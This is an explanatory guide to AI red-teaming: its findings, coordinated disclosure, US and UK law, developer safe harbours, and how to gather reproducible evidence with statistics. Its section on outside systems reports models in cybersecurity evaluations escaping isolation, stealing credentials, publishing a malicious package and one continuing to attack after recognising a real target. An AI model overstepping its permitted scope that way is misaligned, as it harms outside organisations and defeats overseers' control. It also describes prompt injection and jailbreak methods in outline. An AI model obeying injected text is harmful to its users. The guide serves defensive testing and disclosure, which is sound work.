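# From AI red-teaming findings to disclosure and paid work

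## What AI red-teaming finds and how outside reports reach developers

AI red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail in the ways an adversary or a careless user might. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to war games. The Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and American Cold War simulations used red for the Soviet Union. The practice later spread to computer security and, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, to AI. Developers, the companies and groups that train and release models, run their own red teams. Outsiders also do a good deal of testing, and they have to report the problems they find to someone who can fix them.

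Suppose a doctoral student has an AI assistant that reads her email and manages her calendar. An invitation arrives containing a stray sentence, and the assistant acts on it and cancels her lunch. She checks that the developer's rules allow her to investigate, then opens two test accounts, sends herself forty such invitations and finds that eleven work. She notes the model version and the dates, considers what the trick would let an attacker do that they couldn't do before, and sends the developer a report. Its staff make a first check (triage), reproduce the behaviour and ask her to keep quiet for ninety days while they work on it (an embargo). The fix stops most of the invitations. She gets $1,500 from the developer's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for accepted reports, and publishes an account that leaves out the wording she used in the invitations. A firm that sells scheduling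 software built on the same model reads it and asks whether its own product has the problem. She offers to find out for a fee, and they agree which systems she may touch and what she may say afterwards. Because the firm is now her customer, she should disclose that in her next article about it.

Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers tell nobody about the flaws they find, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

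### What testers look for

A finding is a weakness that a tester has observed and can describe, before anyone has judged how serious it is. Reporting forms use other terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common form, uses "flaw" for any condition that lets a system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, and "incident" for a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Conditions that may lead to an incident are called "hazards" by safety engineers and "vulnerabilities" by security professionals.

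The best-known kind of finding is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or adding a classifier that blocks them. As a harmless example, a developer might train a reading-club assistant never to reveal a novel's ending, and a tester might find a wording that gets the assistant to reveal it. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques.

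In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text that makes a model act against its user's wishes. The text sits in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so the attacker may never touch the AI system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The damage is larger with agents, models that can use tools such as a mailbox or a payment system, because whoever controls the text may be able to use those tools.

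Data leakage occurs when a system reveals something it should have withheld, such as its hidden instructions, another user's data or passages from its training material. For example, a shop's chatbot might recite next month's discount code from its hidden instructions. Harmful behaviour can occur without an attacker, as when a user with a nut allergy asks a recipe assistant an ordinary question and it recommends marzipan. Longpre and Appel give more serious examples from real use, including bad mental-health advice and non-consensual intimate imagery.

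Red-teaming can also find ordinary software bugs, since an AI product is mostly software. For example, changing a number in a web address might show a customer the titles of someone else's chats, a flaw that doesn't involve the model. Testers with a background in AI tend to overlook these bugs. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on the older practice of cybersecurity red-teaming. None of the cybersecurity papers described a red team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning the surrounding system for weaknesses. Attackers target whichever part is weakest. Whether a flaw is in the software or the model does matter to someone filing a report, because many developers' programmes accept software bugs and exclude jailbreaks.

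### How a model weakness differs from a software bug

A model's output varies from one run to the next, so a bad answer can be harder to reproduce than a bug in a spreadsheet program, which usually appears every time someone follows the same steps. If a prompt produces a bad answer one time in fifty, a developer who tries it once has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong. An attacker who tries it 200 times has about a 98% chance of getting at least one bad answer, if the tries are independent (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). This is why Longpre and Appel want reports about model outputs to state how often the bad output appears. The cause is also harder to find than in ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues point out that common software vulnerabilities tend to come from an isolated mistake, such as a form that does not check what people type into it, whereas engineers mostly know a model through its inputs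 and outputs and often cannot say why it failed.

Fixes differ too, as David C's comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection shows. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate from the commands the database runs. A language model, by contrast, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. Training and filters can make an injection less likely to work, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way engineers fixed SQL injection. He advises designers to limit what the system can do while it is reading text from an untrusted source. An early analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already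 warned that patches for machine-learning systems often fix only part of a vulnerability and cost money or reduce performance.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic, writing that a company can usually implement a fix once it learns of a jailbreak. They also dispute Google's position that such problems need long-term work across disciplines, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two positions are closer than they appear, because blocking a reported technique is often feasible, but making a model resist every technique is a separate problem, and researchers keep finding new ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording the unfixable weakness as a class and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability within it. A developer can then close a report about one attack without claiming to have fixed the whole class.

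A weakness in one developer's model may also be present in a competitor's, even if the two models share no code. Sinha and colleagues recount that researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) concludes that universal jailbreaks are "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

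The last difference concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can quickly change it for every user, but one that has published the weights can only release a better version. It cannot recall the old copies, and other people will have altered some of them in ways the developer doesn't know about. An embargo therefore helps very little, because the old model is still on thousands of machines when it ends.

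Model weaknesses are still comparable to software flaws, some of which can't be fixed either. Sinha and colleagues, who want AI red-teaming to develop from cybersecurity red-teaming, give two examples: Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the insecure protocol that routes internet traffic. Engineers manage both by blocking known attacks and adding layers of defence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave now report that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, which also weakens a distinction that CSET drew between the two fields. CSET had judged attacks on machine learning to be brittle and more useful as warnings than as threats.

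### How coordinated disclosure arose

Software security also had a long dispute over whom to tell about vulnerabilities, and when. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread across the early internet. Communications of the ACM dates the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, to 14 November, within days of the attack. DARPA (1988), the Pentagon research agency that funded the team, announced it a month later. One of the team's jobs was to be a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. DARPA reasoned that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house to respond alone. The team's coordination centre, CERT/CC, took in reports, worked on fixes with the affected vendors and published advisories afterwards.

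Some researchers lost patience with this, and in 1993 one of them started Bugtraq, a mailing list that published vulnerabilities whether or not the vendor had responded. The practice became known as full disclosure, and vendors hated it. After a year of destructive worms, Culp, the head of Microsoft's security response centre, wrote in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that researchers were handing criminals "blueprints for building these weapons". The cryptographer Bruce Schneier defended full disclosure the next month in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001). He defended it again in 2007, arguing that secrecy helps only if attackers cannot find the flaw themselves and companies will spend money fixing flaws that nobody else knows about, neither of which he believed.

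Most of the field now accepts a compromise called coordinated disclosure, or responsible disclosure, in which the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes only after an agreed time. The compromise depends on the deadline, which gives the vendor time to protect its customers but prevents it from delaying publication indefinitely. An early version from 2000 gave the vendor five working days to reply before the researcher went public. Google later popularised a limit on the whole process, commonly 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

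Embargoes are harder to end for AI models than for software. Once a software vendor ships a patch, publication does little harm to those who install it, but a partial fix to a model doesn't make publication similarly safe. Sinha and colleagues expect longer embargoes involving more parties, and CSET wanted disclosures to tell users how to protect themselves instead of waiting for a patch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the developers who do take jailbreak reports have mostly dropped the embargo's deadline and ask for open-ended confidentiality.

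### The parties and what they want

The developer in the student's example had rules, a form and a budget, but many developers have no form. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% gave no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Without a form, a researcher may report through a coordinator such as CERT/CC or through someone they know at the company.

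Independent researchers want a reply to their reports, public credit, a clear statement of what they may publish and when, protection from legal threats and, in many cases, money. Non-profit evaluators want much the same, and also want the problems fixed and the public to know how well safeguards hold. Their size gives them only limited influence over developers. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper say that developers listen but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables and promise nothing.

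For security start-ups that sell testing or protection, a striking public finding is cheap advertising, which gives them a reason to do good work but also to exaggerate. David C tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd handle incoming reports for companies. They depend on researchers who keep submitting and developers who keep paying, so they have an interest in clear rules and few disputes.

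Developers want to hear about a problem first and in private, with enough detail to reproduce it. In the FLARE-AI consultations with 49 experts, reporters asked for short forms, while recipients asked for thorough ones. A developer told only that "Claude did this" does not know which version was at fault, or whether the user reached it through the website or another company's product. Developers also have less creditable interests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a company that boasts of surviving outside tests has a motive to rate a successful jailbreak as less severe, and that a written record of a known risk could help someone sue it later. They are researchers with grievances of their own, and they identify incentives more than they prove that developers act on them, though the incentives are real. But developers also have to pay people to read every report, including the poor ones.

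Deployers, the businesses that build products on someone else's model, usually cannot change the model. They want to know quickly whether their product has the weakness and what they can do about it, but often nobody tells them. Longpre and Appel note that many products use models without public notice, which makes it hard even to list the companies that should receive a report.

Governments want weaknesses fixed and want to know how exposed the public is. They can act abruptly when they find out some other way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that staff of the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute broadly welcomed public programmes for reporting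 ways around safeguards, but warned that sorting the reports could be costly and that a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They also left open how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models at once, and how to judge its severity without knowing where those models are in use.

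## Getting permission to test and limiting legal risk

The student with the calendar assistant had an easy case because she attacked her own accounts, using invitations she had written herself, and the developer's published rules allowed it. Outside testing is often less clear-cut. Good intentions are a weak defence if a test goes wrong, because liability under computer intrusion laws depends mainly on whether the owner gave permission. Anyone with a difficult case should pay for an hour of a lawyer's time before starting.

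### Checks before the first test

A tester should first find out who owns the system, because different companies often own different parts. The student's assistant might run on one company's model inside another's app and read a calendar hosted by a third. Each company can give permission only for its own part. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes any system that a third party owns or runs, even one under an Anthropic web domain. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports about agents that use outside tools through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for such connections), but only if the testing complies with the third parties' terms.

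Longpre and Appel warn that terms of use may ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of either can cover ordinary research. A script that sends forty invitations might count as automation. Companies revise their terms, so it's worth saving a dated copy.

A testing programme may permit what a company's terms forbid, but only for the work it covers. OpenAI's safety bounty, for instance, covers prompt injections but not jailbreaks. If no programme covers the planned test, the tester can describe it to the company in writing and ask for permission. The lack of a reply doesn't count as permission, and a friendly reply from someone in sales probably doesn't either.

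Testers also need to consider other people's data. The student's test accounts held only invented appointments. If she had used her real inbox, a successful injection could have exposed emails from friends who never agreed to take part. Some material is a crime to possess no matter who approved the test, so she should decide in advance which outputs she will never ask for.

### American law on intrusion, copyright and contracts

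The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), which covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. It carries civil as well as criminal penalties, so a company can sue even if prosecutors don't bring charges (Kaufman & Canoles, *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*). The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. It held that a police sergeant who looked up a licence plate for money had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to search the database he misused. He would have exceeded it by entering a part of the computer that was off limits to him.

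On that reasoning, a tester who enters a jailbreak in her own paid account has a fairly good defense to a CFAA claim, because the developer gave her the account and invited her to enter prompts. Her defense is much weaker if her prompt injection gives her access to another customer's mailbox.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) creates a separate risk because it bans getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as encryption on a program. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and an existing one covers security research. In the last round, researchers asked for another to cover "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, which includes testing for bias. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported them, but the Library of Congress (2024) left the exemption out of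 the rule that took effect that October.

According to Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*, the Copyright Office refused the exemption because its head concluded that the researchers' problem was companies' control of their own platforms, which no copyright exemption would fix. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". This is somewhat reassuring for testers, since it suggests that talking a chatbot out of its safeguards has little to do with section 1201. But a court need not follow the office's view on an exemption, and that view doesn't protect someone who breaks encryption to reach a model's code.

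The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* reached the proposal stage on 28 October 2026. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for medical-device repair, which will get a fuller review, so the security-research exemption looks likely to be renewed. The Office sorted requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and set 7 December 2026 as the first deadline for comments. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027.

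Breach of contract is the legal risk testers are most likely to face. A company that thinks someone has broken its terms can sue, but it can also close the account, which costs it nothing and doesn't require going to court. Losing an account may harm an academic halfway through a study more than a legal threat would. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on research protections, Shayne Longpre said that researchers fear losing their accounts, that this has happened at many companies, and that some also worry about their chances of being hired there.

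### What the Justice Department promised in 2022

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. The department defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to make such systems or their users safer. Finding flaws to extort the owner does not qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before charging anyone under the Act.

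Under the policy, inventing accounts on a hiring or housing site in violation of its terms is also not enough by itself for a federal charge. This helps researchers who create fictional users to test for discrimination. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) interprets this as ruling out most, but not all, prosecutions for exceeding access limits set only by a contract.

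The policy offers less protection than it seems to. Legal experts told Krebs on Security that a defendant cannot use it as a defence in court and that it doesn't prevent civil suits. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws, and the department can change it without Congress's approval.

The policy also fits AI research poorly because the definition depends on a "security flaw or vulnerability". Getting an assistant to leak another user's chats plainly involves one, but measuring whether it gives worse loan advice to people with foreign names may not. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (January 2026), Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI but had not received any.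 The words "solely" and "primarily" could also cause problems for a start-up that breaks into products mainly to win customers, even if it reports everything it finds.

### The British comparison

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is harsher as written. A person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function, intending to access programs or data and knowing the access is unauthorised. The offence requires no damage or bad motive, and it carries up to two years in prison. The Act can apply if either the tester or the target computer is in Britain, so it can cover an American who probes a server in London.

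The Act has no defence for security research. Prosecutors can decide that a case isn't in the public interest, but researchers can't know before they test whether prosecutors will do so. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities. That would protect researchers better than the American policy does, because a defendant could rely on it in court. Testers should check whether Parliament has passed the defence before relying on it.

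### Material that is illegal to hold

Sexual images of children are the clearest case of content that no developer can authorise a tester to keep. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, call this strict-liability content, meaning that a good motive is not a defence. They surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that a lack of guidance on such content was a recurring problem. Their own tool, FLARE-AI, includes a question about it in the first step and directs the reporter to the authorities instead of accepting the files.

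Taking a screenshot of a sexual image of a child and attaching it to a report is dangerous, because it makes a new copy and then distributes it. If a model produces such an image, the tester should stop, write down the time, the model version and the account in words, and contact a hotline (the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain). A lawyer or the hotline can advise on any copy already in the chat history. In automated testing, a script that saves ten thousand generated images to disk may save an illegal one that nobody has looked at. It's safer to filter images before storing them, and to leave deliberate testing in this area to organisations with explicit legal authority.

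Keeping text can also create legal risk. Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Academic research and journalism count as reasonable excuses. A security start-up employee who keeps a model's answers about explosives is less certain to have such an excuse than a university researcher who keeps the same answers.

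### Anthropic's safe harbour, clause by clause

A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to take legal action, and sometimes not to close accounts, over good-faith research that follows its rules. Anthropic's promise is near the end of its disclosure policy, last updated in February 2025, and how much it protects researchers depends mostly on the clauses before it.

The policy covers technical vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own internet-facing systems, such as misconfigurations and SQL injection. It excludes, among other things, "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of prompts and responses. Directly below the exclusions, Anthropic says it welcomes reports of jailbreaks and other safety issues by email, and asks for enough detail for its staff to replicate the problem.

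**Good faith.** Anthropic generally presumes that researchers are acting in good faith if they meet a list of conditions, but it keeps "final and sole discretion" to decide whether they are. Their "sole purpose" in testing must be to find vulnerabilities and report them to Anthropic, which, read strictly, might exclude a doctoral student who also wants a thesis chapter. They must exploit a flaw no further than they need to prove it exists, keep no data, and stay out of other people's accounts. They must not demand payment as a condition of disclosure. They must also wait for written notice from Anthropic before telling anyone else, though Anthropic says it wants only to coordinate the timing.

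**Obeying the law.** Anthropic's policy requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws at all times. This is nearly circular, because legality under the CFAA depends on authorisation, and Anthropic never states outright that research under the policy is authorised. GitHub, by contrast, treats research that follows its bounty rules as authorised under both the CFAA and the DMCA, and grants a limited exemption from its site policies. A researcher could cite these terms in court.

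Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research if the researcher has, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. The promise binds only Anthropic, so a prosecutor or another company whose data the researcher touched could still take legal action. Anthropic also does not commit to leaving the researcher's account open. Unlike Anthropic, GitHub also promises not to report good-faith violations to the police.

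Anthropic can change the policy at any time. The old version still applies to vulnerabilities that a researcher disclosed before the change, but the clause doesn't specify which version applies to work in progress.

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, which sets out the platform's standard terms, takes the opposite position on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne argues that the company should not be the sole judge, that the two sides should look to common practice if they disagree, and that nobody should withdraw protection retroactively. A company would reasonably object that it can't let every intruder certify their own good faith, but Anthropic could address that concern with a written standard and still give up the final decision.

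Anthropic's invitation to email it jailbreaks is good evidence that it wants such reports, and suing someone who accepted the invitation would look bad. But the safe harbour protects research "in accordance with this Policy", and the policy excludes adversarial testing of models. Someone who reports a jailbreak therefore can't tell whether the promise not to sue, the confidentiality condition and the three-day target for acknowledging reports apply. The invitation to report a jailbreak also isn't quite permission to look for one. Anthropic offers a contact address for questions about whether research fits the policy. A tester should write to it before starting, name the account and the planned tests, and ask directly whether the safe harbour covers them.

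### The 2024 proposal and what companies have adopted

In 2024, Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and others asked AI developers to make two voluntary commitments to protect good-faith research. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue over such research if it followed disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for that work. Universities or similar bodies could help vet applicants so that developers didn't choose their own critics. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a June 2024 policy memo by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, described the existing arrangement as an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws.

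The technical half, protection from account suspension, is harder to grant. A developer's monitoring system can't distinguish a researcher who asks a hundred questions about nerve agents from a poisoner who does the same, and a blanket promise never to suspend researchers would help anyone who claims to be one. Vetting addresses this problem, but it's slow and does little for a hobbyist who finds a flaw by accident.

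Developers were slow to commit to both protections. Speakers at an October 2024 workshop co-organised by Princeton CITP were still asking for them. In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

The clearest change since then came in January, when the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor alongside its older "Gold Standard" terms for ordinary software. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if third parties pursue claims over authorised work. The terms cover behaviour such as unintended outputs and safety bypasses, which the Justice Department's definition does not clearly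 cover. They apply only to systems the company owns or controls, and adopting them doesn't change a programme's scope.

It is unclear how many companies have adopted the AI terms. HackerOne named none at the launch. Its announcement lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers have to opt in to the AI terms, so a tester should look for the badge on the programme's own page. Adoption of the older terms is a rough guide. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found them on 171 of the 590 programmes visible to its account (29%), though pwnkit makes testing tools and keeps its raw data private. HackerOne now turns on the older terms by default for new programmes, but owners have to select the AI terms themselves, so adoption of the AI terms may well be lower.

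OpenAI's safety bounty of March 2026 is a different kind of progress because it opens some AI-specific testing to the public. For jailbreaks, OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns and invites researchers to apply. The company therefore still chooses who may test for jailbreaks, which the 2024 proposal was meant to avoid.

### When a test reaches someone else's systems

Permission from a developer or a paying customer does not cover other organisations' systems, which several AI agents entered during approved tests in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity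 evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations in six runs, some as early as April.

All six involved test environments from Irregular, a firm that Anthropic uses for outside evaluations. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice machine to retrieve hidden text. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies that neither had noticed.

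In four runs, the exercise's made-up target shared its name with a real company's web domain. The model couldn't reach the practice machine and found the real company instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the last run, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

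Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure in the models. It has an interest in that interpretation, and by its own account one model kept attacking after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic was in talks with METR, an independent evaluator, about a review.

Whoever is right, the legal lesson for professional testers is that a client can't consent on behalf of an outsider. Anthropic could let Irregular test Claude, and Irregular could let Claude attack Irregular's machines, but neither could authorize an attack on a company that happened to share a name with a fictional one. A contract can settle which of them pays if an outsider sues, but it can't take away the outsider's right to sue. Criminal liability is less clear, since the American and British offences both require intent, and nobody at either company meant to break into anything.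 The next firm will have a weaker argument because it could have read about these cases.

Anthropic lists several controls that might have prevented the incidents, and its account suggests some others. A tester running an agent with hacking tools should do at least the following:

1. Block outbound traffic at the network, then try to reach the internet from inside the environment before the first run. The instructions to the model are no substitute.
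2. Name one person who is responsible for isolation, in writing. Where two companies are involved, each may assume that the other has checked.
3. Check every invented company, domain and package name against the real world. Domains ending in ".test" or ".example" are safe choices, because nobody can register them publicly. Use a private copy of any software registry.
4. Tell the model which systems are in scope and that it must stop if it reaches anything else.
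5. Watch the logs during the run, with an automatic cut-off for unexpected connections or attempts to open accounts. Anthropic had switched off the usual misuse classifiers and monitoring in order to measure the models' full ability, so containment had to do their work.
6. Add a second barrier outside the first. OpenAI's environment was isolated, and its models found a flaw in the isolation.
7. Decide beforehand who will stop the tests and who will call the victims. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts and notified the organisations four days later. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed the break-in.

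## Collecting evidence that a developer can reproduce

Before an engineer can fix the student's calendar assistant, he has to reproduce the hijacking on his own machine. Only eleven of her forty invitations worked, so he may see a few failures in a row and close the report. OpenAI now pays bonuses for high-quality reports. It says a reliable proof of concept (a working demonstration of a flaw) helps its engineers isolate a bug and see when an attacker could exploit it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

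Testers have to keep records as they go, because they usually can't reconstruct them later. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) wanted to re-examine published jailbreak results for *Comparison requires valid measurement*, but the existing logs weren't detailed enough, so they had to run new experiments.

### What to record for each trial

A trial is one attempt from a fresh start. For each one, a tester should save:

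- the model's full name and version, since a label such as "latest" may refer to a different model next week
- the date and time, with the time zone
- the interface (website, phone app, another company's product, or the API, which lets programs send requests directly) and the country
- the settings, including hidden instructions, saved memories, reasoning effort and temperature, which controls how much the output varies
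- the tools the model could use, their permissions, and any safeguards known to be on or off
- the full transcript as text, from the first message to the last, with every tool call
- the trial's number and result, including failures and crashes
- the rule for deciding what counted as success, and who or what applied it

Most reporting systems ask only for the model's name, as Longpre and colleagues found, but a tester should supply the rest anyway.

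*Best Practice*, written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of governments), recommends similar records. It excludes red-teaming, but its reasons apply here too. The same model may have materially different capabilities when served by different providers, and outputs vary even at temperature zero, partly because of how providers batch requests.

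A single screenshot contains almost none of the information a developer needs to reproduce a finding. If genuine, it shows that the output appeared once, but not how many attempts failed or whether the user had earlier told the model to play along. Anyone can also fake a screenshot by editing the text of a web page in their own browser before taking it.

A single failure is sometimes enough to report, though it still needs a transcript. If an assistant shows one customer another customer's chat, the developer needs to know about it however rarely it happens. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and separate it from measurement.

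### How many trials are enough

OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of agent hijacking only if the hijacking is reproducible at least 50% of the time. The announcement sets no minimum number of trials, and a small number leaves the true success rate uncertain. Someone who succeeds in 12 of 20 trials has an observed rate of 60%, but a fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time.

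A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for success rates because it behaves sensibly with few trials. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 12 successes in 20 trials, this comes to 0.584 ± 0.197, or about 39% to 78%. For 60 in 100, it comes to 0.596 ± 0.094, or about 50% to 69%.

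| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% | The attack works often, but the true rate could be below half |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% | The true rate is probably at least half, though only just |
| 11 of 40 | 28% | 16% to 43% | The attack works repeatedly, but probably less than half the time |

The last row is the student's result, which would probably have failed OpenAI's test. In 20 trials, a tester needs 15 successes to bring the bottom of the interval above 50%. Someone with 12 successes can still report the finding, but should give the counts and run more trials if they take little time or money.

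The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that nothing changes between them. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, the fortieth invitation is not independent of the ones before it. Forty copies of one invitation sent to one inbox are also weak evidence of how the attack would work on other people's inboxes. The tester should choose the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as the rate looks high inflates it.

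*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% requirement "far too high of a burden" because a rare failure can still do substantial damage. Rare failures are dangerous because an attacker can keep trying. The threshold makes more sense as a way to keep staff from spending time on reports they can't reproduce, but a developer could get most of that benefit by asking for 200 logged trials of a rare failure.

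### What happens without the technique

The student should also send forty invitations with the stray sentence removed. If the assistant still sometimes cancels her lunch, it may just be bad at managing calendars. If it never does, the sentence very probably caused the earlier cancellations, because the Wilson interval for zero cancellations in forty trials has an upper limit of about 9%, well below the 16% lower limit of her interval for the hijacking.

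To show that a jailbreak works, a tester needs to try the plain request as many times as the disguised one. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods in which each method had about 50 tries at a request and needed only one success, while the plain request was tried only once. They tried each plain request 50 times, at a high temperature, on a Llama 2 model that had been among the safest in the comparison. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two experiments used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that repetition accounted for much of the jailbreaks' apparent success.

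Plain requests also expose test questions that don't need a jailbreak. In the same comparison, a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions counted as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the comparison's ten questions on political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and seven were borderline.

Another useful control is to send the same request to an older or weaker model, preferably one that anyone can download. If that model's answer is just as good, the newer model's failure gives an attacker little new. The dispute over the alleged Claude Fable 5 jailbreak is partly about the lack of such comparisons.

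The tester should search public sources too. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that return information "easily findable via search engines", so it helps to record the search terms, the time spent and which parts of the model's answer the search found. The report should make clear whether the tester found the facts scattered across different sources or together in working order. If the subject is dangerous, an expert can confirm that the information is public without saving a copy.

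### Deciding what counts as success

The rule for success should be set before any output is generated. OpenAI (2026) runs a private biology bounty in which a universal jailbreak has to defeat a biosafety challenge that the company defined beforehand. But a precise rule can still be useless, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example of counting any response that contains the word "hibiscus" as unsafe.

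*PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) recommends submitting the whole test plan to a time-stamped repository before collecting data and explaining any departures from the plan in the final report. This makes it easier to spot a tester who changed the rule after seeing the results. A tester whose plan describes a working attack should keep the repository private.

For technical subjects, the grader needs to know the field. A chemist can see that confidently worded instructions wouldn't work, while a layperson may count any fluent answer as a success. Experts can also record false successes if they unknowingly fill gaps in an answer from their own knowledge, or grade generously because they know which outputs came from the jailbreak. It helps to ask them to list the missing steps, and to give them a mix of unlabeled jailbreak and control outputs. If two experts grade separately,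 their disagreements show how much the result depends on the grader.

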